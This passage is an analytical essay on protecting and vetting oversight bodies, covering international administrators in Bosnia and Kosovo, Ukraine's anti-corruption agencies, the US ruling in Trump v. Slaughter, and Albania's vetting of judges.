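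The High Representative also dismissed officials, and these decisions were harder to treat as Bosnian laws. Knoll (2007) recounts in *Bosnia* that the Constitutional Court challenged his decisions because the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an effective remedy. He responded with an order stating that carrying out the ruling would breach the UN Charter. So although the court could review an imposed law, it could not make him accept a remedy for someone he had dismissed.

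### Behrami and Saramati

In May 2007, the European Court of Human Rights rejected two joined complaints from Kosovo about foreign troops. Agim Behrami's two sons were playing in March 2000 when an unexploded NATO cluster bomb went off, killing one and blinding the other. He sued France, whose troops led the local KFOR brigade, for failing to mark or clear the bombs. Ruzhdi Saramati complained against France, Germany and Norway because KFOR had detained him for months without trial.

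Since neither the UN nor NATO had joined the European Convention, the applicants had to show that the states were responsible. The governments replied that their troops were serving an international operation. The UN told the court that UNMIK was not to blame for the uncleared bombs, because KFOR had not told it where they were.

The court first found that detention was KFOR's responsibility and that UNMIK had taken over the supervision of mine clearance by October 1999. It then attributed the conduct of both to the UN, which put the complaints outside the court's jurisdiction. Attribution was fairly simple for UNMIK, which was part of the UN. It was harder for KFOR because NATO commanded the force and states supplied the troops, but the court held that the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control". The Council had authorised the force, defined its tasks and required reports.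 A permanent member could veto any attempt to end KFOR's mandate, but the judges did not think this alone deprived the Council of control.

The applicants argued that the states should still answer for what their soldiers did. The court rejected this argument, reasoning that reviewing such conduct would interfere with the UN's central task of keeping the peace. It distinguished an earlier case, in which Ireland had seized an aircraft under UN sanctions, because in that case an Irish minister had acted on Irish territory.

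Many international lawyers thought the court had used the wrong test. They argued that responsibility should follow effective control over the particular act, and the Security Council had no role in deciding whether to detain Saramati or mark a field. The ruling also left a gap in accountability, because the court had attributed the acts to an organisation that it could not judge and that had immunity in Kosovo's own courts.

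In October 2007 the court extended the reasoning to Bosnia and rejected complaints from officials whom the High Representative had dismissed. It later became stricter with states, and in *Al-Jedda* (2011) it held Britain responsible for detaining a man in Iraq, although the Security Council had authorised the multinational force there. States can no longer assume that a UN resolution will shield their troops, but this does not help someone whose complaint is against the UN itself.

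In 2004, the Venice Commission proposed a human rights court for Kosovo that could make binding rulings and strike down measures by UNMIK, KFOR or the local authorities, as Molbæk-Steensig (2020) describes in *Hvem har ansvaret for menneskerettighedsbeskyttelsen i Kosovo?* Nobody created the court, and the later advisory panels could not issue binding decisions. Molbæk-Steensig explains the failure partly by the fact that the missions wanted immunity for their staff, which conflicted with their goal of establishing the rule of law.

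### Does foreign oversight weaken local institutions?

Opponents of foreign oversight argue that it keeps local institutions weak. If an outsider will eventually impose a law, politicians can refuse to compromise and avoid blame for the result. Foreign missions may also hire the best local staff, and voters cannot remove foreign officials who make mistakes. In November 2026 Željka Cvijanović, the Serb member of Bosnia's presidency, said that imposed decisions and the weakening of elected institutions had caused disorder, according to 24 Chasa's *Новите членове на Президентството на Босна и Херцеговина встъпиха в длъжност*. Her party would gain power if the High Representative left, but Ferstl (2026) reports in *Bosnien bald ohne Schiedsrichter?* that Petritsch, who imposed the border law, now also questions the office.

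The main reply is that captured institutions cannot reform themselves. A prosecutor who owes his job to a criminal network will not investigate it, and he can dismiss colleagues who try. Guatemala's experience after 2019 supports this. Consuelo Porras, whom Morales had appointed attorney general in 2018, turned against the people who had worked on corruption cases. Swissinfo reports that more than 60 prosecutors, judges, lawyers and journalists went into exile. Her successor, Gabriel García Luna, says she dismissed between 800 and 1,000 employees (WLRN, *Guatemala’s new attorney general vows to dismantle predecessor’s 'repressive' legacy*, 2026).

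But the same events show that little of CICIG's work could survive without it. FECI, the special prosecution unit created alongside it in 2008, remained after 2019 and was used against journalists, judges and political opponents. Pulso's *Nuevo fiscal general de Guatemala asume el cargo* reports that García Luna put FECI into liquidation in May 2026 because the public had lost confidence in it. CICIG had trained prosecutors and helped build the unit, but it could not control who later led them.

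Guatemalans brought about most of the recovery themselves. Voters elected the anti-corruption candidate Bernardo Arévalo in 2023, and he took power despite attempts by Porras's office to stop him. Foreign sanctions put pressure on Porras but did not remove her, and Arévalo could not replace her until her term ended in May 2026. España (2026), in *MP expone ante CIDH uso indebido de la justicia*, reports that in August the prosecution service itself described her years in charge to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights as a period of co-optation and misuse of criminal law.

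The argument about dependence is stronger against the High Representative than against CICIG, because he could make a law without persuading anyone in parliament, while CICIG needed a local prosecutor to bring charges and a local judge to convict. Foreigners can also take a smaller part, by sitting on panels that select judges or by monitoring the vetting of officials. These arrangements leave local people with more experience and responsibility, but depend more on their cooperation.

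### Handing over to local control

Liberia had the clearest handover. The foreign controllers withdrew as the country met its creditors' conditions, and it received debt relief in 2010. But good controls did not always last. In 2019, investigators hired by USAID found that the central bank had bought new banknotes without the legislature's approval and kept incomplete records. By then, both of the people who signed a payment were Liberian, and nobody outside the bank was checking its transactions as they happened.

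Kosovo's institutions took over power in stages. The 2008 constitution gave elected bodies more responsibilities, and a group of supervising states formally ended "supervised independence" in 2012. Local authorities now answer to an ombudsperson and a constitutional court, but outside checks developed more slowly than the transfer of powers. Molbæk-Steensig notes that people in Kosovo still could not take complaints against those authorities to an international court, and that KFOR and the EU's mission kept some policing tasks along with their immunity.

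Bosnia has never completed its handover. In 2008 the Peace Implementation Council, the group of states and organisations that oversees the peace agreement, set five objectives and two conditions for closing the High Representative's office. One objective is to settle who owns state property, and Bosnia's politicians still disagree about it. It helps that the list is public, but leaders who oppose a reform, or who want the office to stay, can easily use it to delay the closure.

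In 2026 the United States pressed for a quicker transfer of power to Bosnian institutions. The High Representative, Christian Schmidt, resigned in May under what he called "enormous" US pressure, according to The Straits Times' *Bosnia seeks new peace envoy after sudden Schmidt exit*. The United States wanted a successor who would carry out the transfer. Serb and Croat leaders wanted the office abolished or weakened, while Bosniak officials wanted its powers preserved, as TAG24's *US and Europeans fail to agree on new diplomat* reports. The American diplomat Louis Crishock took over temporarily on 1 July. He was still in the post after the October elections, and the states on the council's Steering Board had not agreed on a successor.

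The Constitutional Court, which would have to replace much of his authority, is also under attack. N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms* reports that Republika Srpska's assembly has demanded the departure of the court's foreign judges. Crishock replied that anyone who wanted a different court should propose a constitutional amendment, and urged Republika Srpska to fill its vacant seats. Under the constitution, the court has nine judges, including three foreigners and two from Republika Srpska. It needs five for a quorum. If the foreign judges left while both Republika Srpska seats were empty, only four judges would remain and the court could not decide a case.

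## Appointment, removal and budget under political pressure

Republika Srpska has weakened Bosnia's Constitutional Court without changing any law, by leaving its two seats on the court empty. Politicians elsewhere also prefer to weaken an unwelcome overseer rather than abolish it. They can appoint an ally to lead it, dismiss its current head, or cut its budget.

People who design oversight bodies usually protect them at each of these points. To keep politicians from choosing a loyalist, they let the minister or president appoint only someone recommended by a selection panel of judges, professionals or foreigners. To prevent dismissal over a policy disagreement, they give the head a fixed term and allow removal only "for cause", which means for stated reasons such as serious misconduct. To protect funding, they give the body its own line in the state budget, let it send its request straight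 to parliament, or fund it from a levy that lawmakers do not vote on every year.

Governments have found ways around all of these protections. A government that cannot choose the winner of a selection contest may still refuse to appoint that person. In July 2025 Ukraine's cabinet rejected Oleksandr Tsyvinskyi, an anti-corruption detective whom a panel with foreign members had chosen to run the Bureau of Economic Security. Ministers cited his father's Russian citizenship, but appointed him a month later under pressure from donors. A fixed term protects its holder only until it ends, so Guatemala's president waited for CICIG's agreement to expire. A president can also dismiss a protected official and leave the courts to decide whether the dismissal was legal, which may take a year or more.

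A separate budget line makes a cut easier to notice but does not prevent one. Ukraine's 2019 budget set aside 318 million hryvnias, roughly $11 million, for a new anti-corruption court, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Public Council of International Experts vetoes 39 of 113 candidates*. The US Congress went further with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, funding it through the Federal Reserve so that hostile lawmakers could not cut its funding each year. But in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the bureau's director at will, which weakened this protection because the director requests the money. In February 2025 Donald Trump's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half.

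### Ukraine's foreign experts

After the 2014 revolution, Ukraine set up the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) to investigate senior officials and the Specialized Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO) to bring the cases to court. Many Ukrainians thought the judges were the weak point because they were slow, open to political influence and sometimes corrupt. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Ukraine's Bold Experiment* recounts how local campaigners and international donors, mainly the International Monetary Fund, pushed parliament to create the High Anti-Corruption Court in 2018.

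The High Qualification Commission of Judges, a national body, selects Ukraine's judges. For the new court, parliament added a second body, the Public Council of International Experts, to keep corrupt elites from filling the court with their own people. The commission appoints the council's six members, but can choose only from people whom international organisations have proposed, as Ukrinform's *HQCJ elects six candidates for Public Council of International Experts* explains.

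The experts can challenge any candidate who has passed the exam. A challenged candidate appears before a joint session of both bodies and stays in the contest only if a majority of all their members vote in favour, including at least three of the six experts. Four experts can therefore block any candidate, even one whom every Ukrainian member supports. The experts' chairman in the first contest, the retired English judge Sir Anthony Hooper, called this "an effective veto".

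Ukrinform's *Competition to High Anti-Corruption Court* (2019) describes how the experts challenged candidates. They needed only a reasonable doubt about a candidate's integrity or skill, not proof of corruption. They compared candidates' declared assets with their incomes and sent out about a hundred questionnaires, one of which asked why a candidate had bought an apartment for what looked like half its market price. The experts challenged 49 of the 113 candidates who had passed the exam. The joint sessions rejected 39 of them, three withdrew, and seven gave convincing answers. That left 71 people competing for 39 posts. Anyone could watch the interviews on YouTube.

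Some politicians saw the panel as an affront to sovereignty. Before the law passed, Iryna Lutsenko, the president's representative in parliament, objected that an advisory group of foreigners "cannot fully select the composition of the Ukrainian court" (Kyiv Post's *International experts cannot fully select composition*). The final design partly addresses her objection, because the experts can only reject candidates, and Ukrainians rank those who remain and appoint the winners.

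This concession also left the panel's main weakness, which was that its veto could keep out the worst candidates but could not ensure that the best of the rest were chosen. The lawyer Vitaly Tytych warned in Kyiv Post's *40 candidates for anti-corruption court drop out of competition* that the commission could still manipulate the ranking to favour its preferred candidates. Transparency International Ukraine had a precedent for this worry, since the same scoring method had let people who could not explain their wealth onto the Supreme Court.

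The filter became stricter in later contests. The second, announced in November 2023, was for 25 posts, but only seven candidates reached the joint session. Five of them failed there, according to the High Qualification Commission of Judges of Ukraine's *Two candidates continue to participate in the competition* (2025). In the third contest, the experts challenged all 73 people who had passed the exam. Only 22 were left after the joint sessions of February and March 2026, too few to fill the 23 posts, according to the commission's *Competition for the High Anti-Corruption Court* (2026).

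Strict selection can leave seats empty, which slows trials and helps defendants. But Transparency International Ukraine thought the 2026 result was already something of a compromise. Its director, Andrii Borovyk, said in *Competition for the position of HACC judge* that four of the successful candidates had given extremely uncertain answers.

### The law of July 2025

Ukraine's president appoints the Prosecutor General and parliament confirms him, without a comparable selection panel. In the summer of 2025, the ruling party tried to put the anti-corruption bodies under the Prosecutor General's control.

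On 21 July the security service (SBU), another investigative agency and the Prosecutor General's office carried out at least 70 searches aimed at 15 or more NABU employees. NABU said the agencies had no court orders. UNIAN's *Zelenskyy responded for the first time on whether he would intervene* reports that most of the searches concerned traffic accidents, though investigators suspected some employees of links to Russia. The next day, parliament passed bill 12414 with 263 votes, and President Volodymyr Zelensky signed it the same evening.

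The law let the Prosecutor General, a presidential appointee, move cases from the National Anti-Corruption Bureau of Ukraine (NABU) to other agencies and give direct instructions to prosecutors at the Specialised Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office. Only he could formally notify senior officials that they were suspects. He could therefore have kept an inquiry into the president's circle from producing a charge. The law dismissed nobody at NABU, took none of its money and did not change how Ukraine chose its director. The usual protections were still in place, but they no longer mattered much because the Prosecutor General could take NABU's cases away.

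Zelensky defended the government's actions by saying that cases worth billions had been pending for years without explanation, and the SBU said it was countering Russian influence inside NABU. Russian infiltration is a serious risk for any Ukrainian agency in wartime. The government could screen staff for spies, but it is hard to see how giving the Prosecutor General control over who became a suspect would reduce that risk.

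Thousands of people protested in Kyiv, Lviv, Dnipro and Odesa, in the largest demonstrations since the Russian invasion of 2022. Avaz's *Najveći protesti od početka rata* reports that Zelensky signed the law while protesters were in the streets asking for a veto. The EU's enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, called the law a serious step back. Világgazdaság's *Ukrajna arcul csapja az uniót, és visszalép a korrupció elleni harcban* (2025) notes that G7 ambassadors also expressed concern and that the EU had earlier made the two bodies' independence a condition for membership talks. On 31 July, nine days after the first vote, parliament restored the bodies' independence.

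The protesters and the donors acted at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The European Commission's report that November mentioned the protests when it described the reversal, according to EMPR's *European Commission Report Highlights Ukraine's Progress* (2025). Ukraine also depended on Western money to keep its government running during the war, so foreign objections carried far more weight there than in Guatemala.

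The reversal was incomplete. The same law had abolished competitive selection for senior prosecutors and weakened prosecutors' independence in their own cases. Parliament left those clauses in force, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian parliament passes EU-linked prosecution reform bill slammed by anti-graft experts*.

### Ukraine since the reversal

NABU and SAPO later published several investigations that implicated senior officials and associates of the president. In 2026 they accused a criminal network of running scam call centres and bribing prosecutors, police and SBU officers. The investigation led to the dismissal of the Prosecutor General, Ruslan Kravchenko, who fled the country in September. He already held the post in July 2025, and if that month's law had remained in force, he could have transferred the case to another agency.

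In its report of 4 November 2026, the European Commission raised its assessment of Ukraine's fight against corruption. TVN24's *Komisja Europejska stawia warunki Ukrainie* says this was because NABU and SAPO had kept winning final convictions in high-level cases. The Commission wants the two agencies to be able to investigate members of parliament without the Prosecutor General's consent, and it wants the Prosecutor General to be chosen more transparently and on merit. But a ten-point reform plan that Ukraine agreed with the EU in December 2025 "remains mostly outstanding", according to Kyiv Independent's *EU says Ukraine must speed up rule of law reforms* (2026).

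The government has also become warier of foreign experts. Ukraine promised the EU "meaningful involvement of independent experts" in choosing Supreme Court judges (Agency for Legislative Initiatives, 2026), but the Commission now describes "continued resistance" to international experts in judicial appointments. sud.ua's *State Bureau of Investigation Reset and Merit-Based Prosecution* (2026) reports a constitutional dispute over whether such experts may have a decisive vote.

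On 11 November Ukraine's parliament gave a first reading to a bill that would bring back contests for senior prosecutors' jobs, though not for the Prosecutor General's. Prosecutors would hold the majority on every selection panel, and there would be no outside experts. The bill would meet the demand for selection panels but leave the choice with the people reformers wanted to check. In June Anastasia Radina, who chairs parliament's anti-corruption committee and belongs to Zelensky's party, had submitted a bill for an open contest for Prosecutor General with international experts. The authorities have so far refused to consider it.

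Donors have not always held firm either. In September the EU agreed to release money to Ukraine in exchange for a law on judges' integrity declarations. The Ukrainian watchdog Dejure had warned in June that the law would make it easier for judges to escape responsibility for false statements.

On 20 November the heads of NABU and SAPO told journalists that they faced a coordinated media attack and that pressure from the SBU "had never stopped". NABU's director, Semen Kryvonos, said that public trust "is the only thing that protects us in this country" (Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's anti-graft agencies say they face smear campaign*). Some officials under investigation claim the cases are meant to force Ukraine into a bad peace deal with Russia. SAPO's head, Oleksandr Klymenko, rejects this and says the president's office could end the media campaign "in two minutes".

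Zelensky said in a BBC interview broadcast on 26 November that he tried to support the two bodies but could not break the law to do so, because they were independent. This does not really answer the complaint, which was about the SBU, an agency subordinate to the president.

### The American limit on protection from dismissal

Ukraine's parliament is fairly free to decide how well to protect an overseer from dismissal. The US Congress has much less choice, because the Supreme Court has ruled that some protections unconstitutionally limit the president's power.

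For most of the twentieth century the leading case was *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition regulator, from dismissal without cause. Congress then created dozens of agencies on the same model. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Court limited how far Congress could extend this protection. The case concerned the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission could dismiss board members only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the president could dismiss the commissioners only for cause as well. By five votes to four, it held that two layers of protection were too many, because the president could not remove the board members or freely remove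 the commissioners who supervised them. The Court struck down the board members' protection and left the rest of the law in place, so the board kept working but the commission could now dismiss board members at will.

One layer of protection against removal remained lawful until 29 June 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. In March 2025, Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed this only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump claimed none of these and told them instead that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A lower court ordered Slaughter's return, but the Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered the case. It then ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

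Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that officials who use this power on his behalf must answer to him, which they do only if he can dismiss them. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues in the government's name, and Roberts classed all of these powers as executive. Justice Sonia Sotomayor countered in her dissent that the Constitution has no clause on dismissal, and that the Court was upsetting more than a century of practice dating to the first modern independent agency in 1887.

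### What remains open for a new federal agency

The ruling does not define executive power in full, and the majority named several kinds of office whose protection it had not decided.

The most useful exception for oversight covers bodies that exercise no executive power. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and cited an earlier ruling that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may simply help Congress to legislate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, already works this way. Its head serves for fifteen years, and only Congress can remove him.

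It is unclear how far such a body could go in investigating private companies before the president could dismiss its leaders at will. Elsewhere in the opinion, Roberts described investigative powers as "quintessentially executive" and said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. A new agency that licensed AI developers, fined them or made rules for them would clearly fall under the ruling, and the president could dismiss its leaders at any time. Congress could probably still protect the leaders of an agency that studied developers and reported to Congress. It is harder to say whether it could protect the leaders of an agency whose only powers were to investigate, report and force companies to hand over documents.

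The Court treated central banking separately because of its history. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, it kept in place an order that protects Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while she challenges her dismissal in court. The administration had not let her argue her case before dismissing her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Roberts wrote that allowing such a dismissal would turn her protection into "little more than at-will employment" (Ballotpedia). A new agency is unlikely to benefit from this exception, because it could not trace its origins to the national banks of the early republic.

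The majority also left open whether the ruling applies to specialised courts such as the Tax Court. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) adds that "inferior officers", who work under the head of an agency, may still have some protection from removal. That could matter for a chief inspector within a larger department. The ruling does not cover state agencies, and a state can protect its own regulators as far as its constitution allows.

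The Congressional Research Service also lists ways for Congress to limit a president's influence without restricting dismissal. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. Congress can require a minimum number of members before an agency acts, or a majority large enough that at least one member of the minority party has to agree. These rules would slow the agency down, and a president who wanted it to do nothing could exploit them by dismissing the minority members and leaving their seats empty.

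Congress should also plan for losing in court. When the Court strikes down a protection from dismissal, it usually leaves the agency's powers in place. The president might then control a powerful regulator that Congress would never have created on those terms. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this problem in his concurring opinion and noted that taking the powers back would probably require enough votes to override a veto. Congress could avoid this by providing in the original statute that certain powers lapse if the protection is struck down.

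### The case against strong protection

The *Slaughter* majority also argued that voters have no one to punish when an official whom nobody can dismiss makes a bad decision. Roberts added that agencies independent of the president are still subject to politics, because members of Congress gain influence over them instead. Gorsuch gave the example of William Humphrey, the commissioner at the centre of the 1935 case. Humphrey seems to have owed his job mainly to party loyalty, and he had close ties to timber companies that the FTC had investigated. Protection from dismissal does not guarantee neutrality if politicians still make the appointments.

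The United States also tried giving strong protection to a single investigator. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which an independent counsel could investigate the president and senior officials and be removed only for good cause, as *A President Unbound* recounts. Kenneth Starr, one of these counsels, first investigated Bill Clinton's property investments and later Clinton's affair with an intern. Congress let the law lapse in 1999, when both parties had reason to dislike it.

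An article in The Economist described Ukraine's NABU, SAPO and anti-corruption court as "a law unto themselves" and in effect a parallel government, according to UNN's *NABU, SAPO and HACC are turning into a "parallel government"* (2026). It warned that their access to private information could become a political weapon, and said that even people close to NABU were worried about politicisation. This criticism deserves a serious answer, even though some of NABU's suspects have an interest in spreading it. The three bodies are meant to check one another, since a NABU detective has to convince a SAPO prosecutor and then a judge, but this check is weaker if they act together, as the article claims.

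UNN also cites Poland's 2026 decision to disband its Central Anti-Corruption Bureau after it lost public trust. But Poland's prime minister appointed and dismissed the bureau's head, so its failure is better evidence against political control than against independence.

Letting a court decide on removal can keep an overseer answerable without making it depend on the people it investigates. Only the EU's Court of Justice can dismiss the European Ombudsman, and only at the European Parliament's request. The same court hears challenges from the heads of national central banks to their removal. In 2019 it annulled Latvia's suspension of its central bank governor because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of misconduct. The ruling came a year after the suspension, so the process can be slow for both sides. In the United States, *Slaughter* rules out requiring a court's approval to dismiss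 the head of an executive agency.

Peer review is a milder form of outside scrutiny. National audit offices invite colleagues from other countries to examine their work. Ukrainian law provides for outside experts to audit the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU), and a negative finding is a ground for dismissing its director. Such reviewers understand the work and do not answer to the people these bodies investigate. They may also be lenient, because they belong to the same profession and may expect to be reviewed in return.

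Publishing reasons for decisions is the least burdensome safeguard. In April 2025 Ukraine's judicial commission posted its decisions on all seven candidates from that year's joint session (Ukrainian Judiciary's *The HQCJ has published the decisions on candidates* (2025)), so outsiders could check whether it had treated the candidates alike. In 2026 Transparency International Ukraine waited for the written reasons before judging the four candidates it doubted. Investigators cannot publish as freely while a case is open, because suspects would learn what the investigators know. But they can explain afterwards why they dropped a case, which is often the decision that people most suspect of being political.

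## Vetting the people who will hold office

Fixed terms and limits on dismissal protect all officials, including those who should never have held office. After a war or years of corruption, many such people are already in their jobs. Vetting means examining each official or candidate for integrity and competence, with the power to exclude those who fail.

Vetting individuals differs from excluding a whole category of people. In May 2003 the Coalition Provisional Authority in Iraq barred everyone in the top four ranks of the Baath Party from public employment, whatever each of them had done. This took one order and no investigations, but ministries and schools lost many experienced staff who had joined the party to get promoted. Individual vetting is slower, but it is fairer if the vetters can find reliable information about each person.

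### Review and reappointment in Bosnia

Governments can vet serving officials by review or by reappointment. In a review, officials keep their posts unless the reviewers find against them. In a reappointment, the government declares every post vacant and the incumbents compete with outsiders. Reappointment is easier for the vetters because they only have to prefer another candidate, not prove the incumbent unfit. But it suspends job security for good judges as well as bad ones, and a government could also use it to purge independent judges.

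Bosnia's international administrators vetted the police by review. Some officers had taken part in ethnic cleansing during the 1992–95 war, and others were living in homes that refugees had fled. The UN mission's International Police Task Force registered about 24,000 officers and checked their wartime conduct, criminal records, training and housing. When the mission closed at the end of 2002, it had certified nearly 16,000 and refused several hundred. Most of the others had dropped out at earlier stages.

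A refusal barred an officer from police work for life. He could ask the mission to reconsider, but he could not appeal to anyone independent of it, and after the mission ended in 2002 he could not ask for reconsideration either. Bosnian courts could not overturn a UN decision. In 2005 the Venice Commission urged the UN to set up a body to review the disputed cases. The Security Council did not set one up, but in April 2007 its president informed Bosnia's government that the refused officers could apply for police jobs again. This ended the lifetime ban without correcting any mistaken findings, and an officer whom the UN had wrongly refused had no right to his old job.

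From 2000, commissions of local judges and prosecutors in Bosnia examined complaints about their colleagues under international supervision, and very few people lost their jobs. In 2002 the international administrators replaced these reviews with a reappointment process. New councils with Bosnian and foreign members advertised close to a thousand posts and checked applicants' wartime conduct, property and professional record. The councils were also cutting the number of posts and restoring the pre-war ethnic balance, so judges could lose their jobs without having done anything wrong. The number of judges who were not reappointed is therefore a poor measure of how many were unfit.

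### Albania's procedure, step by step

Many Albanians believed that judges took bribes to delay hearings and that prosecutors took them to drop cases. In 2016 Albania's parliament amended the constitution to require every serving judge and prosecutor, along with senior legal assistants, to pass vetting. A new Independent Qualification Commission made the first decision, and a Special Appeal Chamber heard appeals. Parliament barred serving judges from both bodies to avoid conflicts of interest.

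The case of Altina Xhoxhaj, a Constitutional Court judge, shows how the steps fitted together. The European Court of Human Rights' *Vetting proceedings leading to dismissal of Constitutional Court judge were fair* (2021) sets them out:

1. **Declaration.** Xhoxhaj filed three forms, one for each test: her assets and those of her close family, her possible links to organised crime, and her professional competence.
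2. **Checks.** The commission compared her forms with the asset declarations she had made every year since 2003. It also considered a complaint from a member of the public that she had sat in a case despite a conflict of interest.
3. **Preliminary findings.** In March 2018 the commission told her that it had found inconsistencies over some assets, and cash in certain years that her income did not explain. The burden of proof then moved to her.
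4. **Hearing.** She answered in writing and at a public hearing, with a lawyer of her choice.
5. **Decision.** In June 2018 the commission dismissed her, mainly because she and her partner had not shown enough lawful income to buy a flat of 101 square metres, which she had left out of her declarations for years.
6. **Appeal.** The Appeal Chamber examined the case in private. It overturned some of the findings about her assets but upheld the one about the flat, and with it her dismissal.

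Dismissal also brought a lifetime ban on returning to the justice system.

The shift in the burden of proof was the most powerful part of this procedure. A prosecutor would have had to show who had paid Xhoxhaj and for what to convict her of corruption, while the commission only had to show that her spending exceeded her known income. This is a sensible way to look for bribery, because bribes rarely have willing witnesses but often pay for property. However, it is hard on honest judges whose parents gave them cash twenty years ago and kept no receipts. Albanian law treated a genuine inability to get the documents as a mitigating circumstance, but Xhoxhaj gave no evidence that this applied to her.

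The European Court of Human Rights upheld the dismissal in *Xhoxhaj v. Albania*. It found by six votes to one that the vetting bodies were independent, and by five to two that the proceedings were fair and the dismissal proportionate. It did not consider it arbitrary in itself to shift the burden of proof once the commission had made preliminary findings. It faulted the vetting bodies for giving inadequate reasons on the alleged conflict of interest, but considered the findings on assets serious enough to justify dismissal. The court relied heavily on Albania's "pressing social need" to deal with alarming levels of judicial corruption, so it might not approve the same methods in a country with only a few corrupt judges.

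The court has also ruled against Albania over individual dismissals. In June 2026 it found the dismissal of a former prosecutor, Gentian Osmani, disproportionate because the concerns were only about how he had declared family savings in 2011 and 2013. Albanian Daily News' *European Court Rules Albania's Vetting Dismissal of Former Prosecutor Violated Human Rights* notes that the concerns did not involve unexplained wealth.

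### Secret evidence and the international monitors

The test of links to organised crime was harder to apply fairly than the test of assets. A judge can use a bank statement to show how they paid for a flat, but much of the evidence about criminal contacts came from intelligence services. A directorate attached to the Prime Minister's Office wrote the background reports, so a vetting procedure meant to free judges from political influence relied partly on the executive for its information.

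Foreign observers had a formal role in all three tests. The International Monitoring Operation, led by the European Commission, appointed them from among judges and prosecutors with at least 15 years' experience. They did not vote on cases, but they could submit a "finding", which the vetting bodies had to treat as equivalent to an expert opinion and could reject only with written reasons.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Selimi v. Albania* (2025) shows how much influence such a finding could have. In July 2018, shortly before the end of an investigation into the Supreme Court judge Shkëlzen Selimi, the monitors sent the commission a short letter, citing confidential sources in a foreign government, which stated that Selimi had tried in 2015 to stop a suspected drug trafficker's extradition to Italy. Selimi could read the letter and a heavily redacted intelligence report, but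 not the evidence behind them. He asked the commission to disclose the redacted parts or let a representative it chose examine them for him, but it apparently ignored the request.

The evidence Selimi did see was much weaker. Insurance records showed that he had used a car belonging to a distant relative, who was said to be the suspect's driver. Selimi replied that the relative sometimes drove his wife to work. The Appeal Chamber also described him as the reporting judge on a 2014 panel that ruled partly in the suspect's favour. According to the case history in the Strasbourg judgment, the reporting judge was someone else, and the panel had kept the suspect in custody.

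In November 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held that Selimi had not had a fair hearing, because he did not know enough about the allegations to answer them. It did not decide whether the allegations were true. It had reached a similar conclusion about another Supreme Court judge in *Case of Thanza v. Albania* (2023).

Vetters cannot always publish intelligence, since an informant may be killed or a foreign service may stop sharing what it knows. But they can appoint a lawyer with security clearance to test the secret evidence on the official's behalf. This is a weaker safeguard than disclosure because the lawyer usually cannot discuss the evidence with the official. Such a lawyer might still have caught a factual mistake, or shown that an accusation came from someone with a grudge, as Selimi suspected.

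### How many of those dismissed are fit?

Even a fairly accurate vetting process can dismiss more fit people than unfit ones. Suppose a police force has 1,000 officers, of whom 100 are unfit. The vetters correctly fail 80 of the 100 unfit officers and wrongly fail 90 of the 900 fit ones. Of the 170 officers they dismiss, 90, or 53 percent, were fit. Wrongful dismissals outnumber correct ones because the force had nine times as many fit officers as unfit ones.

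Now suppose every dismissed officer appeals to an independent body. It reinstates 60 of the 90 fit officers and, by mistake, eight of the 80 unfit ones.

| | Before appeal | After appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit officers dismissed | 80 | 72 |
| Fit officers dismissed | 90 | 30 |
| Share of those dismissed who were fit | 53% | 29% |
| Unfit officers still in the force | 20 | 28 |

The appeal saves 60 careers but leaves eight more unfit officers in the force. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the eight might do. It looks better if they are merely incompetent than if they tortured prisoners during the war.

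The result also depends on how common unfitness is. If 500 of the 1,000 officers were unfit and the vetters were just as accurate, they would dismiss 400 unfit officers and 50 fit ones, so only 11 percent of those dismissed would be fit. This supports the Strasbourg court's view that widespread corruption can justify a harsher process. But a high dismissal rate does not prove that corruption was widespread, because a process that fails too many honest people also produces a high rate.

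Albania's vetting probably removed some officials wrongly and kept others wrongly, but nobody knows how often. A report on Albania's institutions quoted by Transparency International EU (2026) mentions judges who lost their jobs over minor breaches and others who kept them despite evidence against them. Officers called Public Commissioners could appeal against a decision to keep an official. Radio Nacional's *Procesi i vetingut mbyll siparin, lë pas një sistem drejtësie të brishtë*, an article by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN), quotes a defence lawyer, Julian Mërtiri, who complains that the commissioners left many such decisions unchallenged and that different panels decided similar cases differently. Erida Skëndaj, who leads the Albanian Helsinki Committee, agrees that standards varied, particularly at the start, but thinks the Appeal Chamber made them more consistent.

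### What vetting did to Albania's courts

The Appeal Chamber issued its last decision in March 2026, after a nine-year process. The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026) counts 456 dismissals and terminations, or 57 percent of cases, and 348 people confirmed in office. BIRN's count is slightly lower, with 442 departures among 805 people. It lists 268 dismissals, 105 resignations and 49 people who left without a final decision, which leaves 20 departures unexplained. On either count, a large share of those who left did so before anyone ruled on their fitness. Some probably expected to fail, while others may have been close to retirement or unwilling to spend years under investigation.

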